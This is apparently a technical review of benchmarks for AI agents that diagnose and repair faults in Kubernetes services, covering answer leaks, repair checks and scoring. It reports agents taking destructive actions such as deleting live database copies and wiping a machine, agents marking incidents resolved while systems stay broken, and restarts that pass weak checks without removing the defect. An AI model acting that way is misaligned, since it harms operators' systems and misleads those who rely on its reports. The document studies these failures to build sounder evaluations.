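This is acceptable for Odmark and colleagues' question, which was whether past reports make an agent better. An engineer who has fixed the same fault twenty times should be quicker the next time. But a high score under these conditions doesn't show that the agent could diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

Testers could measure the two abilities separately by running each scenario twice, once with all reports and once without those from the same scenario. They should probably also exclude reports of the same mechanism in other services, because a report that explains how to restore a missing key in one service reveals most of the answer for another.

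### Public benchmarks and training data

Most of these benchmarks are open source, which lets other researchers check and reuse them but also puts the answers online. The code for SREGym's wrong-port problem contains a sentence beginning "The user-service has a misconfigured network port", and AIOpsLab's version contains the expected answer, which is the name of the same service. AIOpsLab's fault library also includes the function that reverses each fault, so an agent that found this code would have the repair as well as the diagnosis.

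An agent with web search could look for this code during a test. Clark and colleagues list web search among Claude Code's tools in their classification of tool calls, although the category that includes it made up at most 3.4% of the agent's calls. Blocking web access would prevent this but wouldn't affect what the model has already learned.

Tian and colleagues concede that memorization is still a risk in SRE-Marathon because all three of its applications are public. They reduce this risk by writing new code faults and requiring the agent to identify the exact commit responsible. A model can't have memorized a commit that didn't exist when it was trained. But this protection weakens once the new faults are public and developers train later models on them.

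What the model remembers also matters. Few operations teams would object if it knew how the Astronomy Shop works, since an engineer would know the company's systems too. But a model can also score well because it knows that the benchmark usually breaks the user service's port, which is no use elsewhere. Private problems in a familiar application would remove most of this knowledge of the faults while still letting the model use what it knows about the application.

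SREGym's results provide an indirect check for contamination. Clark and colleagues compared the 34 problems they took from AIOpsLab and ITBench with 43 new ones with similar faults in different applications and components. If agents had succeeded mainly by remembering the older problems, they should have done worse on the new ones.

The agents mostly did not score lower on the new problems than on the older ones. In runs without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems and 70.5% of the new ones, and Codex rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, fell from 63.7% to 58.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 27.5% to 32.6% with Kimi K2.5. These results are weak evidence against heavy reliance on memorized answers, because the new problems may be easier and a model could have learned the general types of fault from the older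 benchmarks.

SREGym's untried combinations of fault and target could be used as private problems once someone validates them. Most reuse the same generic faults, so testing with them would reveal whether a model had memorized specific answers, but not whether it had learned the list of faults.

Private problems will matter more if developers train agents on these benchmarks. Clark and colleagues want to turn SREGym into an environment for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards, and Tian and colleagues suggest the same use for SRE-Marathon. Such training may well produce better operations agents, but testers would then need faults and applications the agents had not trained on. Otherwise, the score would mostly measure practice on the test.

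### How to test for leaks

A simple leak test is to ask the agent for a diagnosis without giving it telemetry or access to the cluster. The agent still gets the usual prompt, problem name and stored notes. In a test of 90 problems with 24 equally likely causes, blind guessing would get about four right. It would produce ten or more correct answers less than 1% of the time, so a score that high would point to a leak or a predictable choice of faults.

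Real benchmarks don't use all causes equally often, so testers should also compare the result with always guessing the most common cause. In SRE-Marathon's schedule, for example, code bugs have a 27% share before the shares are adjusted for each application.

This test can't detect an injector that is visible inside the cluster. To detect one, testers could do the reverse and let the agent inspect everything except the application and its telemetry. If the agent failed the problem with no access at all but can now name the fault, it must have found some trace of the harness.

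To test whether an agent relies on familiar names, testers change the service names, namespaces and port numbers throughout the system, keep the fault the same, and compare the scores. The new names should be as informative as the old ones. An engineer can infer a lot from a name like "user-service", so replacing it with a random string would make the problem harder even for an agent that remembered nothing about the original problem.

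Testers can check whether an agent has memorized a published answer by moving the fault. If the published problem has a wrong port in the user service, they can put the same fault in another service and keep everything else unchanged. An agent that still blames the user service is probably repeating a remembered answer. A lower score alone is harder to interpret, because the new version might be more difficult. Live systems also vary from run to run, so testers need to repeat either comparison many times.

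Testers can also plant marker strings, which are long random sequences that wouldn't appear by chance. They put a different one in each of the ground-truth record, the injector's logs and the problem's source code, then search the record of the agent's run for them. If one turns up, it shows which barrier failed.

A marker string in published code can also help detect contamination. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included the file or a copy of it. A model that can't may still have learned the file's content without memorizing the string.

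The harness should also log everything the agent reads, including the output of each command. Listing all pods is harmless, but the output might include the injector. Tian and colleagues already record every tool call for scoring, and an audit for leaks could use the same records. The agent must not have access to the log.

Such a log can also reveal answers that came from memory. Suppose an agent correctly reports that the user service has a wrong port and gives the original number, but the log shows it never looked at that service's configuration or any error mentioning the port. The answer must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the prompt, old notes or training data. A lucky guess could explain one such case but not a series of them.

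In some of Odmark and colleagues' runs, the harness discards every retrieved report before it reaches the agent and keeps everything else the same. Testers could adapt this control to discard only stored reports from the same scenario. They could then compare scores with and without those reports to estimate how much the agent gains from having seen the answer before.

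## How does a harness check that the system was repaired?

When the agent signals that it has finished, the harness has to determine whether the repair worked. In the wrong-port example, it can reread the number it changed and test whether users can log in, but either check can pass while the other fails. The agent may also have broken something else, or made a change that disappears at the next restart.

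A sound check of a repair tests four conditions together: the artifact that caused the fault is now correct, user requests succeed, nothing else has broken, and these three conditions hold for a stated time. Published harnesses cover these conditions unevenly, so what counts as a repair differs between them.

### Why each condition fails alone

A check of the artifact can pass while users still get errors. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so an agent can correct a stored value while the running program keeps using the old one. The check can also reject a good repair that the fault's designer didn't foresee, such as a change to the other side of a mismatched connection.

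Successful user requests are better evidence of recovery, but a restart can make them succeed for a while without removing the fault. Some faults also don't affect users. One SREGym problem combines a wrong port with a scheduling mistake that keeps a monitoring pod from starting, and Clark and colleagues point out that end users can't see the scheduling mistake. The test requests must also pass through the faulty service, because a page that doesn't need the user service loads normally even when the port is wrong.

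A harness still has to send requests to the system, because the cluster's own status reports can miss a fault. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), an early test of language-model agents on a demonstration shop called Sock Shop, judged recovery from injected faults by service-level objectives, stated targets for how a service should behave. One objective required every component to stay in the READY state. With the wrong port, the user service's pod can stay ready because its program is running normally.

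The absence of alerts is also weak evidence that the system was repaired. In SRE-Marathon, the main alert for failing requests fires only when the failure rate at the application's entry point stays above 10% for a minute, so a 9% failure rate doesn't set it off. The alert also requires a minimum rate of requests, so it doesn't fire if traffic stops.

An agent that does nothing passes the check that nothing else has broken, but a harness without this check rewards reckless repairs. Suppose an agent deletes the whole social network and installs it again. The port is now correct and new users can log in, but every old post is gone. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level have shown both recovery and acceptable side effects.

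*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks and found side effects of this kind. Agents deleted live copies of data in a Cassandra database and wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. Another task recreated an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Some agents corrected the mismatch but made another server unreachable, so users still couldn't retrieve their data.

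Gao and colleagues also checked whether repairs survived a restart and whether agents cleaned up afterwards. Agents passed 91.5% of the function checks, 80.9% of the durability checks and 38.9% of the clean-up checks. Each kind of check came from a different mix of tasks, so the figures don't show how many working repairs later failed. Only two tasks included clean-up checks. In the server-identity task, agents closed the incident record in 1 of 54 attempts.

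A restart is a useful test on Kubernetes as well. An agent with a shell can edit a file inside a running container and restore service within seconds. The edit is lost when Kubernetes next replaces the pod, because the new pod starts from the original image. A harness can catch such a temporary fix by restarting the service once and repeating its checks.

### What published harnesses check

Chen and colleagues designed AIOpsLab's mitigation check on the assumption that an agent can often solve a problem in several ways. When the agent finishes, AIOpsLab evaluates the state of the entire system, because the agent may have affected services other than the faulty one. Chen and colleagues also want repairs to be specific. If one microservice has a wrong setting, the agent should correct that setting rather than reconfigure everything.

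AIOpsLab checks that the system was repaired only in its mitigation tasks, which make up 13 of its 86 scenarios according to *AOI* (2026), a study of agents for cloud diagnosis. In the others, the agent detects, locates or explains a fault. In AIOpsLab's published wrong-port example, the agent passes if it returns the name "user-service", even if the port is still wrong.

A check that relies on alerts can pass a system that is still broken. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that keeps restarting pods passes 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because the restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place. Two of SREGym's authors also worked on ITBench, so this criticism comes partly from insiders. The weakness matters because agents often restart things. In SREGym, 29% to 40% of the state-changing kubectl commands from Claude Code and Codex were rollouts, which restart a deployment.

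SREGym has a separate mitigation oracle for each problem. The oracle checks both the fault and the system's health, using the success rate of user requests on the client side and the state of the application's processes and the Kubernetes cluster on the system side.

Writing an oracle for each problem takes work, but one general rule would be hard to apply to both a wrong port and a damaged disk. The oracle for the port can compare two numbers, while the one for the disk presumably has to accept databases that run normally on another machine.

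In agent-breakage, Odmark and colleagues evaluate each scenario's `fixed_when` and `regressed_when` conditions with data from Kubernetes and from Prometheus, a database of metrics. Every `fixed_when` condition must pass at the end of the scenario, and no `regressed_when` condition may trigger at any point during the run. An agent that causes an outage and then repairs it therefore fails the `regressed_when` check, even if every `fixed_when` condition passes at the end.

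A scenario's author can also mark a condition with `skip_if_unevaluable`, so that the condition passes if the detector can't reach the data. Odmark and colleagues give the example of a small test cluster where Prometheus is down. This option keeps a missing component from blocking every run, but it can weaken the oracle a lot. If only Prometheus holds the error rate, the scenario can pass because the configuration is correct, even though users still get errors. Recording the result as unknown and repeating the run would be safer.

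### SRE-Marathon's definition of a repaired fault

Tian and colleagues have to judge about sixty faults in one run, so they use a general rule. The agent must execute an intervention that targets a service in the fault's affected scope (the services that the fault may affect), and must complete it before the orchestrator removes the fault. The recorded evidence must then confirm recovery in one of two ways:

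- If the fault's symptom check failed, it must return to a healthy state and stay there.
- If the symptom check never failed, the record must show that the responsible artifact has been corrected.

The repair score is the number of repaired faults divided by the number of injected faults. Tian and colleagues work through an example with four faults.

| Fault | What happened | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
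| 1 | The agent rolled back the faulty service. The symptom check recovered and stayed healthy until the orchestrator removed the fault. | Yes |
| 2 | The agent restarted the service. The symptom check recovered but failed again before the orchestrator removed the fault. | No |
| 3 | The symptom check recovered only when the orchestrator removed the fault. | No |
| 4 | The symptom check never failed, and nothing confirmed a correction of the artifact. | No |

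The score is 1/4. A harness that took one reading soon after the restart would have counted fault 2 as repaired, and one that checked only after clean-up would have counted fault 3. If a healthy symptom check were enough, fault 4 would have earned credit without any repair. Tian and colleagues keep such faults in the total so that repairing a fault before the next measurement doesn't reduce the number of faults an agent can get credit for.

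This rule is weaker than their general description of the repair stage as a check that the underlying fault has been corrected. Once a symptom has appeared, the rule requires only that it go away and not return, even if the artifact is still wrong. A restart that kept a defective service healthy until the orchestrator removed the fault would seem to count as a repair. SREGym's oracles are stricter because they require both a resolved fault and a healthy system.

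### How long the system has to stay healthy

A harness needs to give a repair time to take effect before judging it. In one SRE-Marathon run, the orchestrator gave the checkout service of a demonstration shop a bad image tag at minute 62. Keep-agent, a method that groups alerts by fixed rules and asks a language model for a diagnosis and a repair plan, rolled the service back at minute 65. The symptom check had recovered by minute 70. A harness that checked only once, at minute 66, might have marked a correct repair as failed.

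The orchestrator removed the fault at minute 72, so there are only about two minutes of evidence that this recovery lasted. In SRE-Marathon's main schedule, the service must stay healthy from its recovery until the fault is removed. An agent that repairs a fault early therefore has to keep the service healthy for longer than one that repairs it late, and other faults are more likely to break the same service in that time. Requiring a healthy period of fixed length for every fault would treat agents more equally, but the harness would have to leave each fault in place for longer.

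Two minutes of monitoring is probably enough for a bad image tag, since the pod either starts or it doesn't, but it is too short for a memory leak. Suppose a program starts at 100 megabytes, leaks 10 megabytes a minute and crashes at 500. After a restart it runs normally for 40 minutes, so even a five-minute check would pass with the leak still there. The harness could wait longer than 40 minutes, but it's quicker to check whether the leaking version is still deployed.

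Repairs of metastable failures are harder to check because the system can relapse without anyone changing anything. In SREGym's hotel-booking problem, each request is allowed 30 retries and so can become up to 31 attempts, which means 3,000 requests a second could in principle become 93,000. If an agent restarts the application, the waiting retries disappear and requests may succeed again. But the settings that caused the retry storm are still there, and another brief slowdown could start a new one.

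Clark and colleagues say that such a problem needs an oracle that keeps observing the system to distinguish a recovery from a relapse. Observation is enough if the system relapses under its normal load, but a system that relapses only after a new disturbance could look healthy for any length of time without one. To catch that case, the harness can repeat the brief processor stress during the check and require the application to recover when the stress ends. Gao and colleagues plan a similar check for future tasks, in which their verifier would replay the workload that caused the incident.

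Long windows also slow testing. Testing one combination of agent and model on SREGym takes 270 runs, so a ten-minute window would add 45 hours if the harness ran them one after another. A long window also gives unrelated disturbances more time to disrupt a correctly repaired system. SREGym's noise recurs every five minutes, so a harness that checked the system for five minutes would have to pause the noise or tolerate some errors.

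### Who or what fixed it?

A healthy system at the end of the run doesn't show that the agent repaired it. Kubernetes may have replaced a failed pod, a temporary disturbance may have ended, or the harness may have undone the fault. Checking that the system recovered after the agent acted rules out only some of these explanations. If an agent restarts a service just before the platform would have recovered anyway, the record looks the same as it would for a successful repair.

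A safety controller may also restore the service after the agent breaks it. The controller saves the cluster's state before some of the agent's changes, watches the service for a few seconds afterwards, and restores the saved state if performance gets worse. The agent hasn't repaired anything in this case, because the controller has only undone the agent's own damage. The controller might also reverse a correct repair that briefly makes the service worse, for example while pods restart. The harness should therefore log whether the agent, the controller or the injector made each change.

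It also helps to check which component the agent changed. In an SREGym problem with a missing environment variable in the shop's frontend, agents looked for the fault elsewhere, and one raised a low memory limit on a different component. If the frontend had recovered for some other reason a minute later, a check based only on the order of events would have counted that change as the repair. SRE-Marathon's affected scope is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it can include many services besides the faulty one.

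Some of SRE-Marathon's credited repairs depend on this wide scope. When run on the Kimi K2.5 model, Codex and a simple agent called ReAct each received a little credit for repairs, but neither agent targeted the faulty service in any fault that was later repaired. Tian and colleagues explain that all such credit came from actions on other services in the scope. These could be real repairs, since an agent can fix a mismatched port by changing the caller, or they could be coincidences.

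No-action runs would help to separate the two. If the symptom persists in every no-action run but clears soon after the agent's change, the agent probably fixed it. If it clears at about the same time without an agent, the agent should get no credit. SRE-Marathon's existing no-action recordings could show which symptoms clear by themselves. One recording per schedule isn't much evidence on a live system, so testers would need several.

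### The wrong port, worked through

The following check applies the four conditions and an attribution rule to the wrong-port fault. It is a made-up example, not code from a benchmark, and its times and thresholds are illustrative. Times are in minutes and seconds after the fault was injected.

```
before the fault:
    save pod counts, error rates and 20 sample posts

at 0:00:
    change the user service's port from 9090 to 9999

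when the agent signals that it has finished, or at 30:00:
    every 10 seconds, test:
        ARTIFACT   callers use the port where the program listens
        REQUESTS   at least 19 of 20 test logins succeed
        REST       the 20 sample posts still exist, and outside
                   the affected scope pod counts are unchanged and
                   error rates are at most 1 point higher

    a test cannot run                 -> UNKNOWN
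    no round passes within 3 minutes  -> NOT REPAIRED
    a round passes                    -> continue for 5 minutes
    any later round fails             -> NOT REPAIRED
    all later rounds pass             -> REPAIRED

    credit the agent if the result is REPAIRED and the agent
    completed a change in the affected scope before the first pass

only then:
    restore port 9090 and reset the application
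```

The table shows the result for an agent that restores the port, an agent that restarts the user service, and an agent that investigates until its time runs out without changing anything.

| | Correct fix | Restart | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's change | Restores port 9090 at 6:00 | Restarts the pods at 6:00 | None |
| Check begins | 6:30 | 6:30 | 30:00 |
| Artifact | Passes | Fails | Fails |
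| Requests | Pass from 6:40 | Fail | Fail |
| Rest of the system | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Result | Repaired, at 11:40 | Not repaired, at 9:30 | Not repaired, at 33:00 |
| Credit | Yes | No | No |

The restart does not fix the fault because the wrong port is part of the desired state, so Kubernetes starts the new pods with the same faulty connection. The pods still report ready, so a harness that checked only readiness would pass all three agents. After the no-action run, the harness restores the port and logins succeed within seconds. A harness that checked the system only then would get the same healthy result as after the correct fix.

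The thresholds need testing as well. Suppose 0.5% of logins fail at random when the application is healthy. A round of 20 then has two or more failures about 0.45% of the time, and because the agent needs 30 further good rounds after the first, the check would reject about 13% of correct repairs. With a background error rate of 0.1%, it would reject fewer than 1% of them. Testers can find such problems by running the check repeatedly on a system without a fault. They could also require a success rate over the whole five minutes, so that one unlucky round doesn't decide the result.

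### Rollbacks, workarounds and corrected defects

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether every way of restoring service deserves the same credit. Tian and colleagues give equal credit for a rollback and a corrected patch, and list this as a limitation of their scoring. A rollback removes the new feature along with the defect, so a developer still has to write a version that works.

Giving rollbacks and patches equal credit still seems right for a test of incident response. Users get the service back either way, and a rollback restores a version that has already worked in production. A patch written during an outage can contain a new defect that unit tests don't catch. If patches earned more, agents would have a reason to write code when a rollback would be safer. A test of software maintenance could reasonably reward the patch more, because that job includes keeping the feature.

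Workarounds are harder to check because they can leave the defect in place. In the constructed example, an agent could make the user service's program listen on port 9999. Callers would reach it again, and the check would pass because it only requires the two ports to match. A stricter check requiring port 9090 would reject this change. The looser check is fairer if nothing else depends on port 9090, since the application then behaves as it did before. Gao and colleagues take a similar view in their planned tasks, where different designs can pass the same behaviour tests.

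A scheduled restart of a leaking program is different, because the leak continues and the service depends on the restarts. This workaround may be the best available response if another team owns the program. SRE-Marathon's rule could give it full credit if the symptom stayed absent for long enough. SREGym's rule would presumably give it no credit, the same as an agent that did nothing would get.

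A harness can avoid both outcomes by reporting separately whether service returned and whether the defect is gone. A rollback would pass both tests, and a scheduled restart would pass only the first. Testers could then weight each result according to the job they want the agent to do.

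## What do the agent's own diagnosis and report add?

A harness can check whether a repair worked without using anything the agent wrote. Most harnesses collect a diagnosis anyway, and an operations team would also want a report. The report usually states what was wrong, what the agent did, and that the system is now healthy. The harness can compare the diagnosis with the ground truth and the account of actions with its own command log, but it has to examine the system to check the claim of health.

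An agent's claims about its actions are the easiest to check. To test whether their agent had used the reports of past incidents it received, Odmark and colleagues measure what share of the tools used in the past incident also appear in the new run. They didn't ask the agent because they consider such self-reports prone to hallucination (a model making things up). If the old report lists three tools and the agent uses those three plus five others, the overlap is complete. A symmetric measure would divide the three shared tools by all eight, which would penalize the agent for investigating further.

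A log of commands also shows what the agent left out. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that manage cloud services for the company MontyCloud. The agents completed their tasks, but existing tests didn't catch when they departed from the expected policies and validation steps. If an agent reports that it verified a fix, a harness can check its commands for a test request.

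### How often is "resolved" wrong?

Clark et al., Tian et al. and Odmark et al. don't report how often an agent claims success while the system is still broken. Their harnesses record most of the data needed to measure this, and some of the published figures give a rough idea of the rate.

In SREGym, Codex failed to repair the system in 36% of the runs without noise. Its average repair time was 376 seconds, counting each run that hit the 1,800-second limit as 1,800 seconds, so at most 21% of runs can have hit the limit. At least 15% of runs therefore ended early with the system still broken, presumably because Codex had submitted its work as finished. The same calculation gives no useful bound for Claude Code or Stratus, because their average times were much longer.

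SRE-Marathon includes an extreme case, Runbook, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Runbook takes one scripted action for each new incident and marks the incident resolved at its next turn if the action succeeded. It executed 179 actions over three runs, so it probably marked nearly as many incidents resolved. Only four of those actions targeted a service whose fault was later repaired. Many of the other "resolved" reports may still have been true, since the orchestrator removes each fault after a few minutes, but they aren't evidence of a repair.

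A harness could measure false claims directly by having the agent end each run with "healthy", "not healthy" or "unsure". Suppose an agent answers "healthy" in 80 of 100 runs and the harness confirms 68 of those answers. Then 15% of its claims of success are false. This rate would be useful to an operations team, which has no ground truth to consult during a real incident. Testers should also publish how often the agent answers "healthy", because an agent that always answers "unsure" never makes a false claim of success.

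### Does a correct diagnosis lead to a repair?

The table shows how often SREGym's agents got the diagnosis, the repair or both right in the runs without noise. The counts are out of 270 runs and are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent and model | Both correct | Diagnosis only | Repair only | Neither | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
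| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 164 | 32 | 40 | 34 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 144 | 45 | 28 | 53 | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 148 | 18 | 64 | 40 | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 74 | 35 | 35 | 126 | 68% | 22% |

Including the noisy runs, agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. A diagnosis is therefore a poor substitute for checking the system. With Sonnet 4.6, 30% of Stratus's successful repairs followed a diagnosis that the oracle marked wrong.

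An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still not repair it, because it picks the wrong remedy or never acts. SRE-Marathon has examples of both. The ReAct agent, running on Kimi K2.5, took 46 actions, 44 of which targeted faults that were never repaired. For 34% of the faults, Keep-agent, on the same model, located the fault correctly but took no action on the faulty service.

An agent can sometimes repair a fault it has misdiagnosed, because many remedies work without knowledge of the cause. An engineer can move jobs off a faulty machine without knowing which component failed, or undo a recent change without knowing what was wrong with it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *STRATUS*, the paper that introduced the Stratus agent, that engineers usually restore service before they analyse root causes.

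Persistence also helps agents repair faults they have misdiagnosed. In runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It also ran 66 commands to inspect the system, compared with 17. This extra effort largely disappeared in noisy runs. Stratus made 1.6 attempts after either kind of diagnosis, and its repair rate after a wrong diagnosis fell to 44%. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time in these runs.

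The oracle also rejected some diagnoses that were partly right. In the metastable problems, agents usually found the bad application setting but never connected it with the limit on processor or memory use. These partial diagnoses were sometimes enough for a repair.

Clark and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two repair rates that diagnosis helps guide the repair. This is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis and a separate 90% chance of a repair, and the other half are hard, with a 30% chance of each. Agents would then repair 75% of the problems they diagnosed correctly and 37.5% of the others, even though the diagnosis had no effect on the repair. That gap of 37.5 percentage points is within the range in SREGym, which is about 25 to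 46 points. A better test would give the agent the correct diagnosis in a random half of the runs and compare the repair rates.

Writing a diagnosis may hinder the repair. In one SREGym problem, the harness sets an invalid password on the Valkey database, and a service that depends on it crashes because it can't log in. Agents often blamed a low memory limit, although a basic connection test had succeeded and only the login had failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password setting several times and still blamed the memory limit. Clark and colleagues observe that agents tend to read later evidence as support for a cause they have already written down. SREGym requires a written diagnosis before the repair, which could strengthen this tendency. Running the same problems without the diagnosis step would show whether it does.

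### Scoring a diagnosis

SREGym's diagnosis oracle uses a language model to grade the agent's diagnosis against the ground truth by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three questions about location cover whether the agent named the right component, separated it from components that failed as a result, and avoided blaming a healthy one. Three cover the fault itself, including its mechanism and details such as the wrong port. The last three cover scope, meaning which components the fault involved and its effects.

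Each group counts for a third of the score, so the score is the number of "yes" answers divided by nine. The pass mark is 7/9. An agent with no "yes" answers in one group can reach only 6/9, so it fails.

A diagnosis can still pass even if it includes very little about the cause. For the wrong-port fault, an agent might write, "The user service is the source of the problem, and requests that need it are failing." This should earn all three points for location and all three for scope. It leaves out the mechanism and the details, but one of the nine questions checks that the diagnosis doesn't name a wrong type of fault, so it scores 7/9 on a literal reading of the checklist. A strict judge might give it a lower score, and testers could prevent this kind of pass by making the question about the mechanism compulsory.

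Clark and colleagues tested the judge on 100 diagnoses that a human expert had also labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default judge, agreed with the expert on 95 diagnoses. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. Kappa was 0.70 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.76 with Kimi K2.5.

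GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.94. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist and not on the choice of model. But the models could also be making the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 differed from the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, while they differed from each other on only three. Since each verdict is pass or fail, both models must have differed from the expert on the same 12 diagnoses. Either the models share a weakness or the expert, who worked alone, read the checklist differently.

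The judge, Sonnet 4.6, also powers Claude Code and one version of Stratus in these tests, and it might be more lenient toward diagnoses written in its own style. Without noise, Claude Code's diagnosis rate was 2.6 percentage points above Codex's, which is too small a difference to rank them when the judge disagrees with the expert on 5% of cases. Testers could have all three models score every diagnosis to see whether the ranking changes.

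SRE-Marathon scores the answer with a program instead of a judge. The agent must name exactly the faulty service and the responsible artifact, and the program compares these with a table of accepted names. Anyone with the recording can reproduce the score, but a correct cause worded differently from the table gets zero. Clark and colleagues say that in their experience this happens often with label matching, which is why they chose a checklist.

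Exact matching may also favour agents that give answers in a standard form. Runbook reports the service named in the alert and a cause from a fixed table, and it located 36% of the faults. Seven of the nine methods that used Kimi K2.5 did worse. Some of them may have diagnosed the faults more accurately than Runbook but worded their answers badly, though the scores can't show how many.

Agent-breakage asks the agent to pick a category from a list and gives 35% of the diagnosis credit for a closely related category. For example, an agent gets partial credit if it picks "processor throttling" when the recorded cause is the badly set resource limit that led to the throttling. Odmark and colleagues found that without this rule, about 17% of runs with correct reasoning got no credit for diagnosis. However, a category doesn't identify the faulty service.

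Exact matching suits training, since a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to write persuasive diagnoses instead of correct ones. But a judge is fairer to agents that weren't built for the benchmark. Testers could combine the two by having the agent name the service and artifact in fixed fields, matching those exactly, and using a judge to score only the explanation.

### What an agent can earn without a repair

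Benchmarks often combine diagnosis and repair into one number. SREGym's end-to-end rate is the share of runs in which both are correct. Agent-breakage uses a weighted sum of detecting the fault (0.20), diagnosing it (0.30), fixing it (0.30) and causing no regressions (0.20). Odmark and colleagues give partial credit because an agent that finds a fault but runs out of time has still achieved something.

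SRE-Marathon's Marathon-Score follows each fault through three stages. The agent must correlate the fault (group its alerts into an incident), locate it and repair it. Each stage is worth a third of a point, but a stage counts only if the agent has passed the ones before it. If a, b and c are 1 for success at correlation, location and repair and 0 for failure, the score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

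where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation and 0 otherwise.

Tian and colleagues work through an example with four faults. The agent correlates, locates and repairs fault 1, for a full point. It correlates fault 2 but names the wrong artifact, for a third of a point. It puts an alert from fault 3 into the same incident as fault 2, but each incident can match only one fault, so fault 3 scores zero. Fault 4 doesn't appear in any incident, so it also scores zero. The total score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4 = 33.3. One attempt at a forbidden operation would halve it to 16.7.

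The table compares the scores an agent would get for a single fault if it caused no regressions and attempted nothing forbidden. All scores are converted to a 100-point scale.

| What the agent achieves | SREGym end-to-end | Agent-breakage | Marathon-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Detects the fault and groups its alerts | 0 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Also diagnoses it correctly, but no repair | 0 | 70 | 66.7 |
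| Detects and repairs it, with a wrong diagnosis | 0 | 70 | 33.3 |
| Diagnoses and repairs it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A high combined score can therefore hide a complete failure to repair. On one agent-breakage scenario, in which a low processor limit slows a service, the agent averaged 0.69 with reports of past incidents and 0.72 without them. An agent could score about 0.70 by always diagnosing the fault and never fixing it, or by always fixing it and never choosing the right category.

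ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built for SRE-Marathon, scored 25.6 with Kimi K2.5 without locating a fault or taking any action on the system. This was the second-best result among the methods on that model. All its points came from grouping alerts, which ordinary program code does before the model starts.

The end-to-end rate and the Marathon-Score can also leave out real repairs. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 2.3% of SRE-Marathon's faults, but none of these repairs added to its score because it hadn't passed both earlier stages. Users still benefit much more from a repair with a wrong explanation than from a correct explanation without a repair. Testers should publish the repair rate beside any combined score, as SREGym and SRE-Marathon do.

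### The agent's own checks

Some agents check their own work before they stop. Chen and colleagues built Stratus around a procedure called undo-and-retry. Before a repair attempt, Stratus saves the state of the system. It then runs a plan of at most 20 commands and measures the problem's severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If the severity has risen, Stratus undoes the commands.

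For example, a plan to install a bad image might raise the severity from 15 to 30, and Stratus would undo the plan, bringing the severity back to 15. A plan to move work off a machine might raise the severity from 12 to 18 and then lower it to 9. Stratus would keep that change, because only the severity at the end of the plan counts.

Stratus decides whether it has finished by checking that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. Chen and colleagues regard each check as weak evidence alone, so all three must pass. If any fails, Stratus goes back and tries another plan, up to nine times.

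With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Stratus solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, but the results suggest that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix. The full procedure took about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

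The safety rule guarantees only that a change made nothing measurably worse, not that it repaired the fault, since Stratus may keep a change that leaves the severity unchanged. Even this guarantee depends on being able to undo changes perfectly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some changes, such as those to an application's own data or to outside systems, are hard to reverse.

The three final checks cover more, but they have no access to the ground truth. Stratus passed the eight ITBench problems that restarts can solve. Restarts work on these problems because the fault injector doesn't recognize the replacement pods, so the faults don't come back. An agent that sees only healthy readings can't tell whether it removed the defect or a restart only cleared the symptoms.

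An agent's checks can also repeat the mistake in its diagnosis. If it wrongly attributes a service crash to a lack of memory, it may raise the memory limit, find that memory use is now normal and stop, even though logins still fail because of a bad password. Stratus reduces this risk by running the same three checks whatever the diagnosis was. A harness can also check for the specific fault, because it has a record of which password it changed.

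## What happens when one fault hides another?

Checking for a specific fault is fairly simple if nothing else is wrong with the system. But some harnesses inject several faults at once, Kubernetes corrects some problems by itself, and the application may have defects that nobody injected. A fault can then exist without causing symptoms (a masked fault), or the agent can blame the failure on something else.

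Researchers in automatic program repair have the same problem with code that contains several bugs. *Towards Interaction-Aware Validation Oracles for Multi-Fault Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2025) describes four ways two faults can relate. One fault can hide another (masking), or make another visible or worse (cascading). Two faults can together cause a failure that neither causes alone (synergy), or they can have no effect on each other (independence). The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments. Its distinctions also apply to running services.

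Al-Bataineh gives the example of a short function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. It contains a division by zero, a wrong conversion formula and excessive rounding. The division crashes the program only for readings that end in 5, and the crash hides the other two mistakes. A test with another reading could reveal them. On a live service too, whether one fault masks another can depend on which requests users send.

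### When the platform hides the fault

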